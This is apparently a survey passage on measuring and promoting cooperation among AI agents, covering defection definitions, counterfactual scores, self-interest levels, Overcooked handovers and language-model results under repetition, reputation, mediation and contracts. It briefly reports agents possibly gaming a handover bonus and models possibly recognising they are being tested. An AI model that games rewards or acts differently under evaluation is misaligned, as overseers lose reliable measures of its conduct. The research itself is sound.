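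*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* offers a partial answer for programs that can read each other's code. Such programs can still fail to coordinate if each expects the other to give way. The paper defines a fallback that gives each player the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the concert game, the fallback is 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the same point that limited the stubborn robots above. If the players believe that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate, under some further conditions each prefers a program that accepts at least the fallback. They might not agree on anything better, so the guarantee can leave them well short of an efficient outcome.

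A guarantee can also change what the owners ask for. If two insistent robots get (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), insisting is never worse for either owner than being flexible, and it is better when the other robot is flexible. Both owners may then choose insistent robots and end up with (2, 1), when two flexible robots would have given them (3, 1.5). The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, discusses this danger in its research agenda. It proposes, as one condition, that an agent's demands should be the same as if its counterpart had refused to take part in the improvement. Owners would then need to verify what each other's agents would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place. Whether they can do without such proof is still an open question.

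## Measuring how cooperative an action or policy is

Most attempts to measure how cooperative an action or policy is compare it with something that didn't happen. An owner has to make a similar comparison to find out what an agent would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place. The measures differ in what they compare the conduct with, and that choice can change whether the same conduct counts as cooperative.

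### Gain for one, loss for the group

People use the word "defection" for everything from the prisoner's dilemma to overfishing, but Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, knew of no formal definition and proposed one. It starts from a profile s, which lists what every player is doing. Let Pⱼ be player j's payoff and αⱼ a non-negative weight for how much that payoff counts. An action a by player i is a **defection** from s if it meets two conditions:

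- **Personal gain:** Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
- **Social loss:** Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Players cooperate when they keep to a profile even though at least one of them could defect from it. Suppose both robots clean the kitchen and the weights are equal. If Alice's robot switches to errands, her payoff rises from 2 to 3 but the total falls from 4 to 3, so the switch is a defection.

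Turner shows that a Pareto improvement is never a defection. Agents that share a reward cannot defect, because none of them can gain while the group loses. If the weights are equal, agents whose payoffs always add up to the same total cannot defect either.

It also follows that nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can gain by leaving it. Two robots in an equilibrium where neither cleans therefore count as defectors only if somebody has chosen mutual cleaning as the reference.

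The definition is awkward when one robot exploits the other, because it can count refusing to be exploited as a defection. If Alice's robot cleans while Bob's runs errands, she gets 0 and he gets 3. If her robot then stops cleaning, she gets 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2, so her robot defects. The result would be stranger if exploiting a cleaner gave Bob 5 instead of 3. His robot would not defect by exploiting hers, since that would raise the total from 4 to 5, but hers would defect by refusing to be exploited.

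Whether an action counts as defection also depends on how the owners' payoffs are weighted. If Alice's payoff counts at least twice as much as Bob's, her robot can abandon mutual cleaning without defecting. Turner suggests that the weights might come from bargaining, in which case the owners have to settle their dispute over fairness before anyone can identify a defector.

In the stag hunt, caution can count as defection. With the earlier payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag and 2 for a hare, a hunter whose partner hunts stag 40% of the time expects 1.6 from hunting stag and 2 from taking a hare. But taking a hare lowers the pair's expected total from 4.4 to 3.2, so it is a defection. The same holds whenever the partner hunts stag between a quarter and half of the time. Many people would hesitate to call this hunter a defector, because the hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does and the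 hunter gains nothing from the partner's loss.

Turner hoped the definition would help researchers classify the policies agents learn. In Gathering, for example, they could choose a profile in which nobody fires the beam and test which departures from it are defections, instead of treating all firing as defection. Turner acknowledges that somebody would still have to choose the profile. The definition also only distinguishes defection from non-defection, without measuring whether one defection is worse than another.

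### What a self-interested agent would have done

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) compare the outcome with the one a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave. The comparison is made within a chosen horizon of time and space. They propose this as a replacement for judging cooperation by eye, and apply it to a range of behaviours in social dilemmas and predator-prey games.

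The measure requires only finding the best selfish policy with the other agents' policies held fixed. This is a single-agent decision problem, because the other agents can then be treated as part of the environment.

A simple score can illustrate the idea. Let π₁ be the policy of Alice's robot, π₂ that of Bob's robot, and π₁* the policy that would serve Alice best against π₂. If V₂ is Bob's payoff, then

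score = V₂(π₁, π₂) − V₂(π₁*, π₂).

Suppose the robots meet once and Bob's robot cleans regardless of what Alice's robot does. If Alice's robot cleans too, Bob gets 2. A self-interested robot would have run errands and left him with 0, so her robot scores 2 − 0 = 2.

Now suppose they meet every day and Bob's robot plays tit-for-tat, cleaning on the first day and then copying what Alice's robot did the day before. If a payoff tomorrow is worth more than half as much to Alice as the same payoff today, her robot serves her best by cleaning every day. A self-interested robot would therefore clean every day, so Alice's robot scores 0 for doing so. The table gives the average daily score of Alice's robot over a long period.

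| | Bob's robot always cleans | Bob's robot plays tit-for-tat | Bob's robot never cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot always cleans** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Alice's robot plays tit-for-tat** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice's robot never cleans** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat robots keep the kitchen clean forever, and both score 0. A robot scores 2 if it keeps cleaning for a partner that never cleans, even though its own owner gets nothing. Only a robot that never cleans for a tit-for-tat partner gets a negative score. Its own owner also loses 1 a day, so the score reflects poor planning rather than selfishness.

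The scores against tit-for-tat also depend on the horizon. If only the first T days count, a self-interested robot would clean every day except the last, when it would run errands. A robot that always cleans therefore scores 2 in total, whatever T is, so its daily score is 2 when T is 1, 0.2 when T is 10 and 0.02 when T is 100.

A score of this kind also needs a rule for ties. Suppose Bob's robot finds a candle that Alice would like and Bob doesn't care about. A self-interested robot might give it to Alice or throw it away, since both are equally good for Bob. If we assume it would throw the candle away, giving it to Alice counts as cooperative. If we assume it would give the candle to Alice, doing so scores zero, and throwing it away gets a negative score.

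### Sacrifice or reciprocity

Whether zero is the right score for tit-for-tat depends on what "cooperative" should mean. In biology, according to a review essay in Inference, a cooperator accepts a loss so that another individual benefits. Alice loses nothing in the long run by cleaning alongside a tit-for-tat robot, so by this definition her robot deserves no credit. The robot that keeps the stairs clear for its own convenience also rightly scores zero, because a selfish robot would have done the same.

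In everyday speech, though, two parties who keep a bargain because each expects the other to keep it are a standard example of cooperation. The score does not fit this usage. It also conflicts with the aim of designing learning equilibria, where each agent already does as well for its owner as a self-interested agent could and so, ties aside, scores zero.

Turner's definition has the same consequence when applied to the repeated game as a whole. Two tit-for-tat robots with patient owners are in equilibrium, so neither has an opportunity to defect, which the definition requires for cooperation. The definition gives the opposite answer when applied to a single day, because either robot could gain 1 that day by running errands.

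The comparison with self-interest therefore seems better suited to measuring sacrifice than to measuring cooperation in general. Measuring sacrifice is still useful, because an agent's conduct in a long game reveals little about its motives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether seemingly cooperative acts are actually selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts an early, related exchange. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had found that sophisticated players did not defect throughout a repeated game, and Nash replied that this did not show it would be irrational to defect in a single round.

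*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) tests how planning affects cooperation separately from concern for a partner. Each simulated agent gives its partner's interests a fixed weight, and the experimenters vary how far ahead it plans. Planning further ahead doesn't increase the agent's concern for its partner, but it can greatly increase cooperation if the agent expects strong reciprocity and modestly reduce it if the agent expects little. Someone who only counted cooperative moves could therefore mistake better planning for greater concern. Comparing the agent with a self-interested one that plans equally far ahead would avoid this mistake.

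People appear to use a different comparison when they judge whether someone helped. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that these judgments depend on what the person intended and what difference the action made. On any given day, Bob is 2 better off if Alice's robot cleans than if it does not, regardless of what a selfish robot would have done, so by that standard her robot made a difference even against tit-for-tat.

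In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) also use counterfactuals, to measure how far an agent is accountable for an outcome in a stochastic game. A self-interested agent may be accountable for a good outcome without having sacrificed anything for it.

### How much agents would have to share

Giving up 1 so that someone else gains 2 is easier to justify than giving up 1 so that they gain 1.1. Willis and colleagues measure how strong the temptation to defect is in a particular game. Suppose each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

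Rᵢ′ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

The **self-interest level**, s*, is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. At s = 1 the agents share nothing, and at s = 1/n each receives an equal part of the total. In a social dilemma, cooperation always raises the total, so every agent prefers to cooperate at s = 1/n. The level therefore lies between 1/n and 1, and the higher it is, the less the agents need to share.

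In the kitchen, cleaning lowers the reward of a robot's owner by 1 and raises the other owner's by 2. If each robot keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, a robot that cleans loses s and gains 2(1 − s), so it prefers to clean as long as s is below two thirds. The threshold for the two fishing firms is also two thirds, because a firm that switches to heavy fishing gains 2 and costs the other firm 4. Each firm would have to hand over slightly more than a third of its profits before light fishing became the better choice. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange profits in this way, since quotas leave each nation with a reason to overfish.

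The worked example is a public goods game in which players can cooperate to different degrees. Each of n players has 1 dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies each player's contribution by k₁ up to a limit, and by a smaller number k₂ beyond that limit, then divides the total equally among the players. Both multipliers are above 1 and below n. Without sharing, a player gets back less than a dollar for each dollar contributed, so nobody contributes.

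When players keep a fraction s of their payoffs and share the rest, a player who contributes another dollar gives up s dollars and receives k/n dollars in total, where k is the multiplier that applies. Players contribute up to the limit if s is between k₂/n and k₁/n, and everything if s is below k₂/n. Suppose there are four players, the limit is 50 cents, k₁ is 3 and k₂ is 2. Players who keep 80% of their payoffs contribute nothing and end with 1 dollar each. Players who keep 60% contribute 50 cents each and end with 2 dollars, and players who keep 40% contribute everything and end with 2.50 dollars.

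For more complex games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents:

1. They train a single agent alone, then add more agents one at a time, each rewarded only for its own results.
2. They introduce reward sharing and lower s in stages, with 18 million steps of training at each stage.
3. They repeat the process from five random starting points and find the value of s with the highest average total reward.
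4. The estimate is the largest s whose total is not statistically worse than that best result.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder. If even they become cooperative at some value of s, there is probably no selfish equilibrium at that value.

In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four agents left enough apples to regrow. In groups of five or more, each agent bore less of the harm from overharvesting, and the agents soon stripped the patches bare. In one recording of Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start but left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples; its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

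The table gives the average total reward near the estimated levels. Both games have seven agents.

| Fraction each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate a level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward values an apple it gets 2.5 times as much as an apple that any one of the other six agents gets. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total reward. That game did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma, so it has no level to estimate.

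The estimate for Clean Up is less certain than the one for Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues treated a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have risen to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as for Commons Harvest. Starting conditions also matter. Agents that had learned each game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, but they learned more slowly.

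### A grade for the situation

The self-interest level is a property of the game, not of the agents playing it, although the paper describes it as a metric of players' propensity to cooperate. It measures how much an agent would have to care about others, or share with them, before it preferred to cooperate. In the cleaning game, the level is two thirds whether a robot always cleans or never does.

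A game's level, s*, can still help in judging an agent. A robot that cooperates in a game with a level of 0.55 has resisted a stronger temptation than one that cooperates in a game with a level of 0.9. And if a designer knows that an agent weighs its own reward at s and its partner's at 1 − s, where s is at least one half, the designer can predict that the agent will cooperate in any two-player social dilemma where s* is above s.

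Like total welfare, the level requires a common scale for the owners' rewards. If we multiply all of Bob's payoffs in the kitchen by 1.5, his robot's cleaning lowers his payoff by 1.5 and still gives Alice 2. The robot then prefers to clean only if s is below 2/3.5, or about 0.57. The level falls from 0.67 to 0.57 even though neither owner's preferences have changed.

### Working together or side by side

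Reward can be a misleading measure of how well agents cooperate, even when they share it and so have no temptation to defect. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) found this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it before time runs out. Both cooks receive the same reward. In one kitchen layout, neither cook can make soup without the other. In another, the cooks can pass onions across a counter, but either can also do the whole job alone.

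The measure describes each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that become true or false after it. Two actions are interdependent if one agent's action makes true something that the other agent's later action requires, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. In this game, a **constructive interdependence** is in effect a useful handover. The onion must end up in the soup, the giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The last two conditions exclude handovers that merely pass the onion round in a circle.

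The researchers tested four agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. In the layout where joint work was optional, COLE and HSP each earned 120 when paired with their own copies, but COLE made about 10 useful handovers and HSP made fewer than 2.

They then paired each agent with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE averaged 0.6 useful handovers, while a fully cooperative partner would have made 4.4, and it ignored 89% of the scripted cook's attempts. HSP and FCP ignored every attempt.

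A user study paired the agents with people, 31 of them after a pilot with five. The table shows the averages.

| | Reward, joint work optional | Useful handovers | Human attempts ignored | Reward, joint work required | Useful handovers | Human attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
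| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams with more useful handovers also earned more when the layout required joint work (a correlation of 0.81), which is not very surprising, since they couldn't make soup without a handover. The correlation of only 0.19 when joint work was optional is more informative, because it means that a good team score there gives almost no indication of whether the agent responded to its human partner.

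However, agents can cooperate well without handovers. If Alice's robot cleans upstairs while Bob's cleans downstairs, neither depends on the other's actions, but they may have divided the work well. In the study, people tried to start handovers and the agents mostly ignored them, which is better evidence of poor cooperation than the low number of handovers alone.

An agent can also help without passing an object, for example by opening a path its teammate could use. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a score, the Intended Cooperation Value, that credits this help even if the teammate goes another way. The score uses the agents' policies to estimate how an action affects teammates' certainty about what to do, and how well the agents' preferences align. Certainty alone would be a poor sign of help, because a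 robot that blocks one of two corridors also leaves its partner fairly certain about which way to go.

Biswas and colleagues used their measure as a training signal. They added 0.3 times the number of constructive interdependences to the task reward and trained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps. All three learned to make more useful handovers, while their task reward stayed about the same. This makes the agents more responsive to a partner who wants to work jointly. But since the extra handovers did not produce noticeably more soup, the agents may have made some of them only to earn the bonus. An agent could collect it by leaving onions on the counter for its partner when carrying them to the pot itself would have been just as quick.

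## Cooperative agents and rules that make cooperation pay

An agent that hands over onions only to earn a bonus will probably stop when the bonus ends. A designer who wants cooperation to last can build agents that tend to cooperate whether or not they are rewarded for it. Alternatively, the designer can let the agents stay selfish and keep the bonus, or some other rule that makes cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation then depends on the rules as well as the agents, so the same agent may cooperate on one platform and defect on another.

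### Cooperative intelligence

In 2021, Allan Dafoe and five co-authors argued in *Nature* that AI needs "cooperative intelligence". According to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (University of Waterloo, 2021), they meant the ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action, and they thought it unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

The year before, Dafoe and colleagues had listed four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. A self-driving car crossing several busy lanes needs the first three. It has to work out whether the driver behind will make room, signal its intention, and convince that driver that it will move along instead of blocking the lane. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish general cooperative intelligence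 from a narrow kind, which solves a few kinds of problem and fails when conditions change, like that of a robot that shares the cleaning only with copies of itself.

But a car that predicts other drivers well can also predict which of them will brake if it cuts in. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. A description of a cooperative agent therefore must cover its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

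Cecilia Tilli's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation covers both cooperative agents and rules that make cooperation worthwhile. It lists 27 properties in five clusters, which came out of a workshop with researchers from universities and industry.

| Cluster | Some of its properties |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | altruism, spite, patience |
| Modelling itself and others | predicting how others will respond, judging whom to trust |
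| Communication and commitments | keeping promises, persuading, deceiving |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | recognising and following norms, punishing those who break them |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | pursuing goals, finding Pareto improvements, resisting exploitation |

Capability and propensity need separate tests because an agent may, for example, be very good at deceiving others but almost never do it, or try often and fail. Tilli doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes in a call for research that a propensity such as punitiveness can help in some settings and harm in others. A readiness to punish removes the gain from defecting, but it can also start an endless feud with a partner who has a different idea of fairness.

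The list offers a research programme instead of a definition. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how strongly a given agent has it. For example, language-model agents used a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, separates properties an agent shows on its own from those that appear only in relation to other agents.

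The list doesn't include a way to weigh the properties against one another. One robot might be generous but easy to exploit, and another selfish but certain to keep its promises. The list describes how they differ but doesn't rank one as more cooperative than the other.

### Why cooperating in a toy game is weak evidence

Counting how often an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma would be simpler but may be unreliable. Tilli warns that a model may know the game from its training data or recognise that it is being tested, especially if the test looks nothing like its normal work.

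Models are also sensitive to framing. If a model cooperates in a story about flatmates cleaning but defects in one about rival firms, its choice depends more on the story than on the incentives.

An agent may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example in GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In some cases its written reasoning correctly identified the action that was best whatever the others did, but it then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Counting its cooperative moves would make it seem more concerned for other players than the other models were, when it may only have reasoned less well.

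More complicated games don't solve the problem, because success in them also depends on general reasoning ability. Tilli would still use simulated games, but to check predictions. Researchers would measure an agent's properties, predict how it will behave, and then see whether the prediction holds in the games.

### Models that reason before they act

If some cooperation comes from incompetence, better reasoning should reduce it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a one-off public goods game. Each of four players either keeps an endowment or puts it into a fund, which is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o generated was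 to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the step-by-step procedure may itself have introduced some of the selfishness.

They also compared models from four companies with versions built to reason at length. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Standard model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
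| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. It hardly changed Claude's behavior, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected without it. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned in total.

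In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to contribute to a common fund, which grew by 60%, and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the agent punished.

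Groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment the researchers adapted. Groups of o1-mini contributed 5.4, and their cooperation collapsed over time. The other reasoning models did not all free-ride. OpenAI's o3-mini settled at contributing about half the endowment at its low and medium reasoning settings. At the high setting it swung between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

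Contributions were a poor guide to a group's earnings. GPT-4o-mini groups contributed 14.9 tokens and earned 41.4 per agent per round, while o3-mini groups at the low setting contributed 9.3 and earned 43.7. This can happen because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment costs the two agents 4 tokens in total, and GPT-4o-mini used a larger share of its sanctions to punish. The difference in earnings is small compared with the variation between runs, but the GPT-4o-mini groups, whose actions looked more cooperative, did no better than the o3-mini groups. They earned only slightly more than the 40 tokens that agents would get if nobody contributed or punished.

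Later results don't support a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning, and they speculate that companies now train even their standard models on the output of reasoning models. But they told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal. A model that defects when told to maximise its points may just be following instructions, so its defection is weak evidence of its disposition.

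In studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model it compared either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all.

Recent reasoning models respond to their partners' reputation and behavior. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 61.9 with partners of good reputation and 41.5 with partners of bad reputation. The partner's strategy during the game had an even larger effect. These models seem to cooperate when they expect it to be worthwhile, so rules that make cooperation worthwhile should work on them.

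### Rules for selfish agents

A cooperation mechanism, as Tewolde and colleagues use the term, leaves the agents free to act as they would have without it and adds no value from outside. It also has to make cooperation stable among agents that care only about themselves. Talk alone fails this test, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. They compared four kinds of mechanism:

- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again and remember what each did.
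- **Reputation:** agents meet new partners each round and see their records. One version shows only the partner's own recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's past partners had behaved, and their partners in turn.
- **Mediation:** an agent can hand its decision to a third party that has published its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

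Mediation can solve the kitchen problem in one round. Suppose the mediator has both robots clean if both delegate to it, and sends a robot on errands if only that robot delegates. If Bob's robot delegates, Alice gets 2 when hers does too and 1 when hers runs errands. If Bob's robot acts for itself, Alice gets the same whether hers delegates or runs errands. Delegating is therefore never worse for Alice than running errands, and is sometimes better.

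A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose each owner pays the other 1.5 whenever the other's robot cleans. If both robots clean, the payments cancel out and each owner gets 2. If Bob's robot cleans and Alice's runs errands, she gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If only her robot cleans, she gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 if neither does. Alice is now better off if her robot cleans, whatever Bob's robot does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

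### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium s\* and another outcome a that every player strictly prefers, so that uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s\*) for every i, then under each mechanism some **subgame-perfect equilibrium** gives the players the payoffs of a. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so it doesn't rely on threats that a player would rather not carry out. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it requires the fuller version.

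The proof adapts grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in a, and if anyone deviates, everyone falls back on s\*. With mediation and contracts, the agents fall back on s\* if they fail to adopt the right proposal.

Reputation is harder, because a robot that refuses to clean for a known defector should keep its good reputation. In the proof, an agent's label changes from good to bad only if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. To apply this rule, an observer has to know who the partners were and what they had done before, so the proof uses the fuller record. With the shorter record, the researchers prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and the threats that sustain it may not be credible.

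The same weaker guarantee covers the repetition and reputation games in the experiments, which showed only the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. A robot that defects gains 1 immediately, then loses at least 1 in each of the next three rounds, for an expected loss of at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. A selfish robot would therefore cooperate if it expected the others to react this way.

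However, it might not expect that, since universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem also doesn't determine which of several better outcomes the agents should choose. In one equilibrium of the concert game, both robots choose at random, which gives Alice about 1.33 and Bob about 0.67. Both would prefer going to Bach together, which gives Alice 4 and Bob 1, or to Stravinsky together, which gives them 2 each. The theorem applies equally to both outcomes, so Alice and Bob still need a bargaining rule or another way to choose between them.

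### What language models did with the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms by having six models play in every possible combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts left out the games' names and used neutral labels for the actions, which reduces the risk that a model recites a familiar answer. A model could still recognise the payoffs.

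Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three social dilemmas. In a public goods game, three players' contributions grow by half and are then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers name prices from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

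The table gives the average scores, with universal defection again at 0 and full cooperation at 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, full record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
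| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best overall and by far the best in the public goods game, but repetition did best in the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, both versions of reputation scored slightly lower than no mechanism. The version with the fuller record did worse than the one with the short record in every game, although it has the stronger theoretical guarantee.

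Tewolde suggests that the difference depends on how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation system gives the agent a history to interpret. The models seem to have interpreted this history badly. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although in theory they should have cooperated less.

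The ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or a contract and the models then voted on which to use, so one good proposal was often enough. The reputation systems gave the agents no similar chance to agree on what a bad record means, and a version that did might score much higher.

### Selection for high payoffs

People tend to copy or buy the agents that earn the most. To imitate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more against the current mix, for 1,000 steps. The payoffs, on the same scale, changed as follows. (The calculation does not work for reputation, where partners change every round.)

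| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, whereas adding a mechanism led selection to remove the models that used it badly. This is strong evidence for the rules view, because the same pressure that eliminates unconditional cooperation makes cooperation nearly universal once the rules reward it.

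There are two reasons for caution. First, selection acted on only six existing models, none built to exploit the mechanisms. Second, the model that lost out when there was no mechanism cooperated more or less at random. A better-designed agent, such as one that cooperates only with partners it has good reason to trust, might have survived longer.

### Contracts and the division of the gain

Average payoffs can be high even when the split is uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

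*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Andreas Haupt and colleagues, had already addressed the same problem for learning agents. In its scheme, reinforcement learners can agree on binding transfers of reward. According to Tewolde and colleagues, under some versions of this scheme every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest total welfare. This guarantee is stronger than the one in Tewolde and colleagues' own theorem, but the resulting outcomes can be very unequal.

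In the kitchen example, suppose Alice's robot can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. It proposes that both robots clean, with a large fine for failing to, and that Bob pay Alice 0.9. Alice would get 2.9 and Bob 1.1. Bob's robot should accept, because Bob would get only 1 without a contract. The total is as high as it can be, but Alice takes 95% of the gain.

Negotiation doesn't necessarily fix this. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that write and negotiate their own contracts, and finds that they bargain poorly when their positions are unequal. People are also most likely to disagree about what is fair in those cases.

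In a busier setting, a simulated marketplace, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) found that mediation kept its advantage but contracting collapsed. The volume of trade was 8,330 under mediation but only 2,717 under contracts. An agent could delegate to the mediator in one step, while a contract took several. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the broader objection that comparisons of mechanisms mostly ignore what the mechanisms cost. In the kitchen, cooperation is worth 1 extra to each owner, so if writing and enforcing a contract cost each of them more than that, they would be worse off than in the original dilemma.

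### Agents that recognise themselves in others

One proposed mechanism tells agents how alike they are, without changing the payoffs or the number of rounds. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they were playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, from 0% to 100%.

The score matters if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose both robots plan to clean, and Alice's considers running errands instead. If Bob's robot would make the same switch with probability b, Alice expects 3(1 − b) + 1 × b = 3 − 2b from the switch, which is less than the 2 she gets from cleaning if b is above one half. The researchers call a strategy a **similarity equilibrium** if no agent expects to gain by switching, given this reasoning. At b = 0 it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium,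 and at b = 1 it is a strategy that would be best for everyone if all agents used it.

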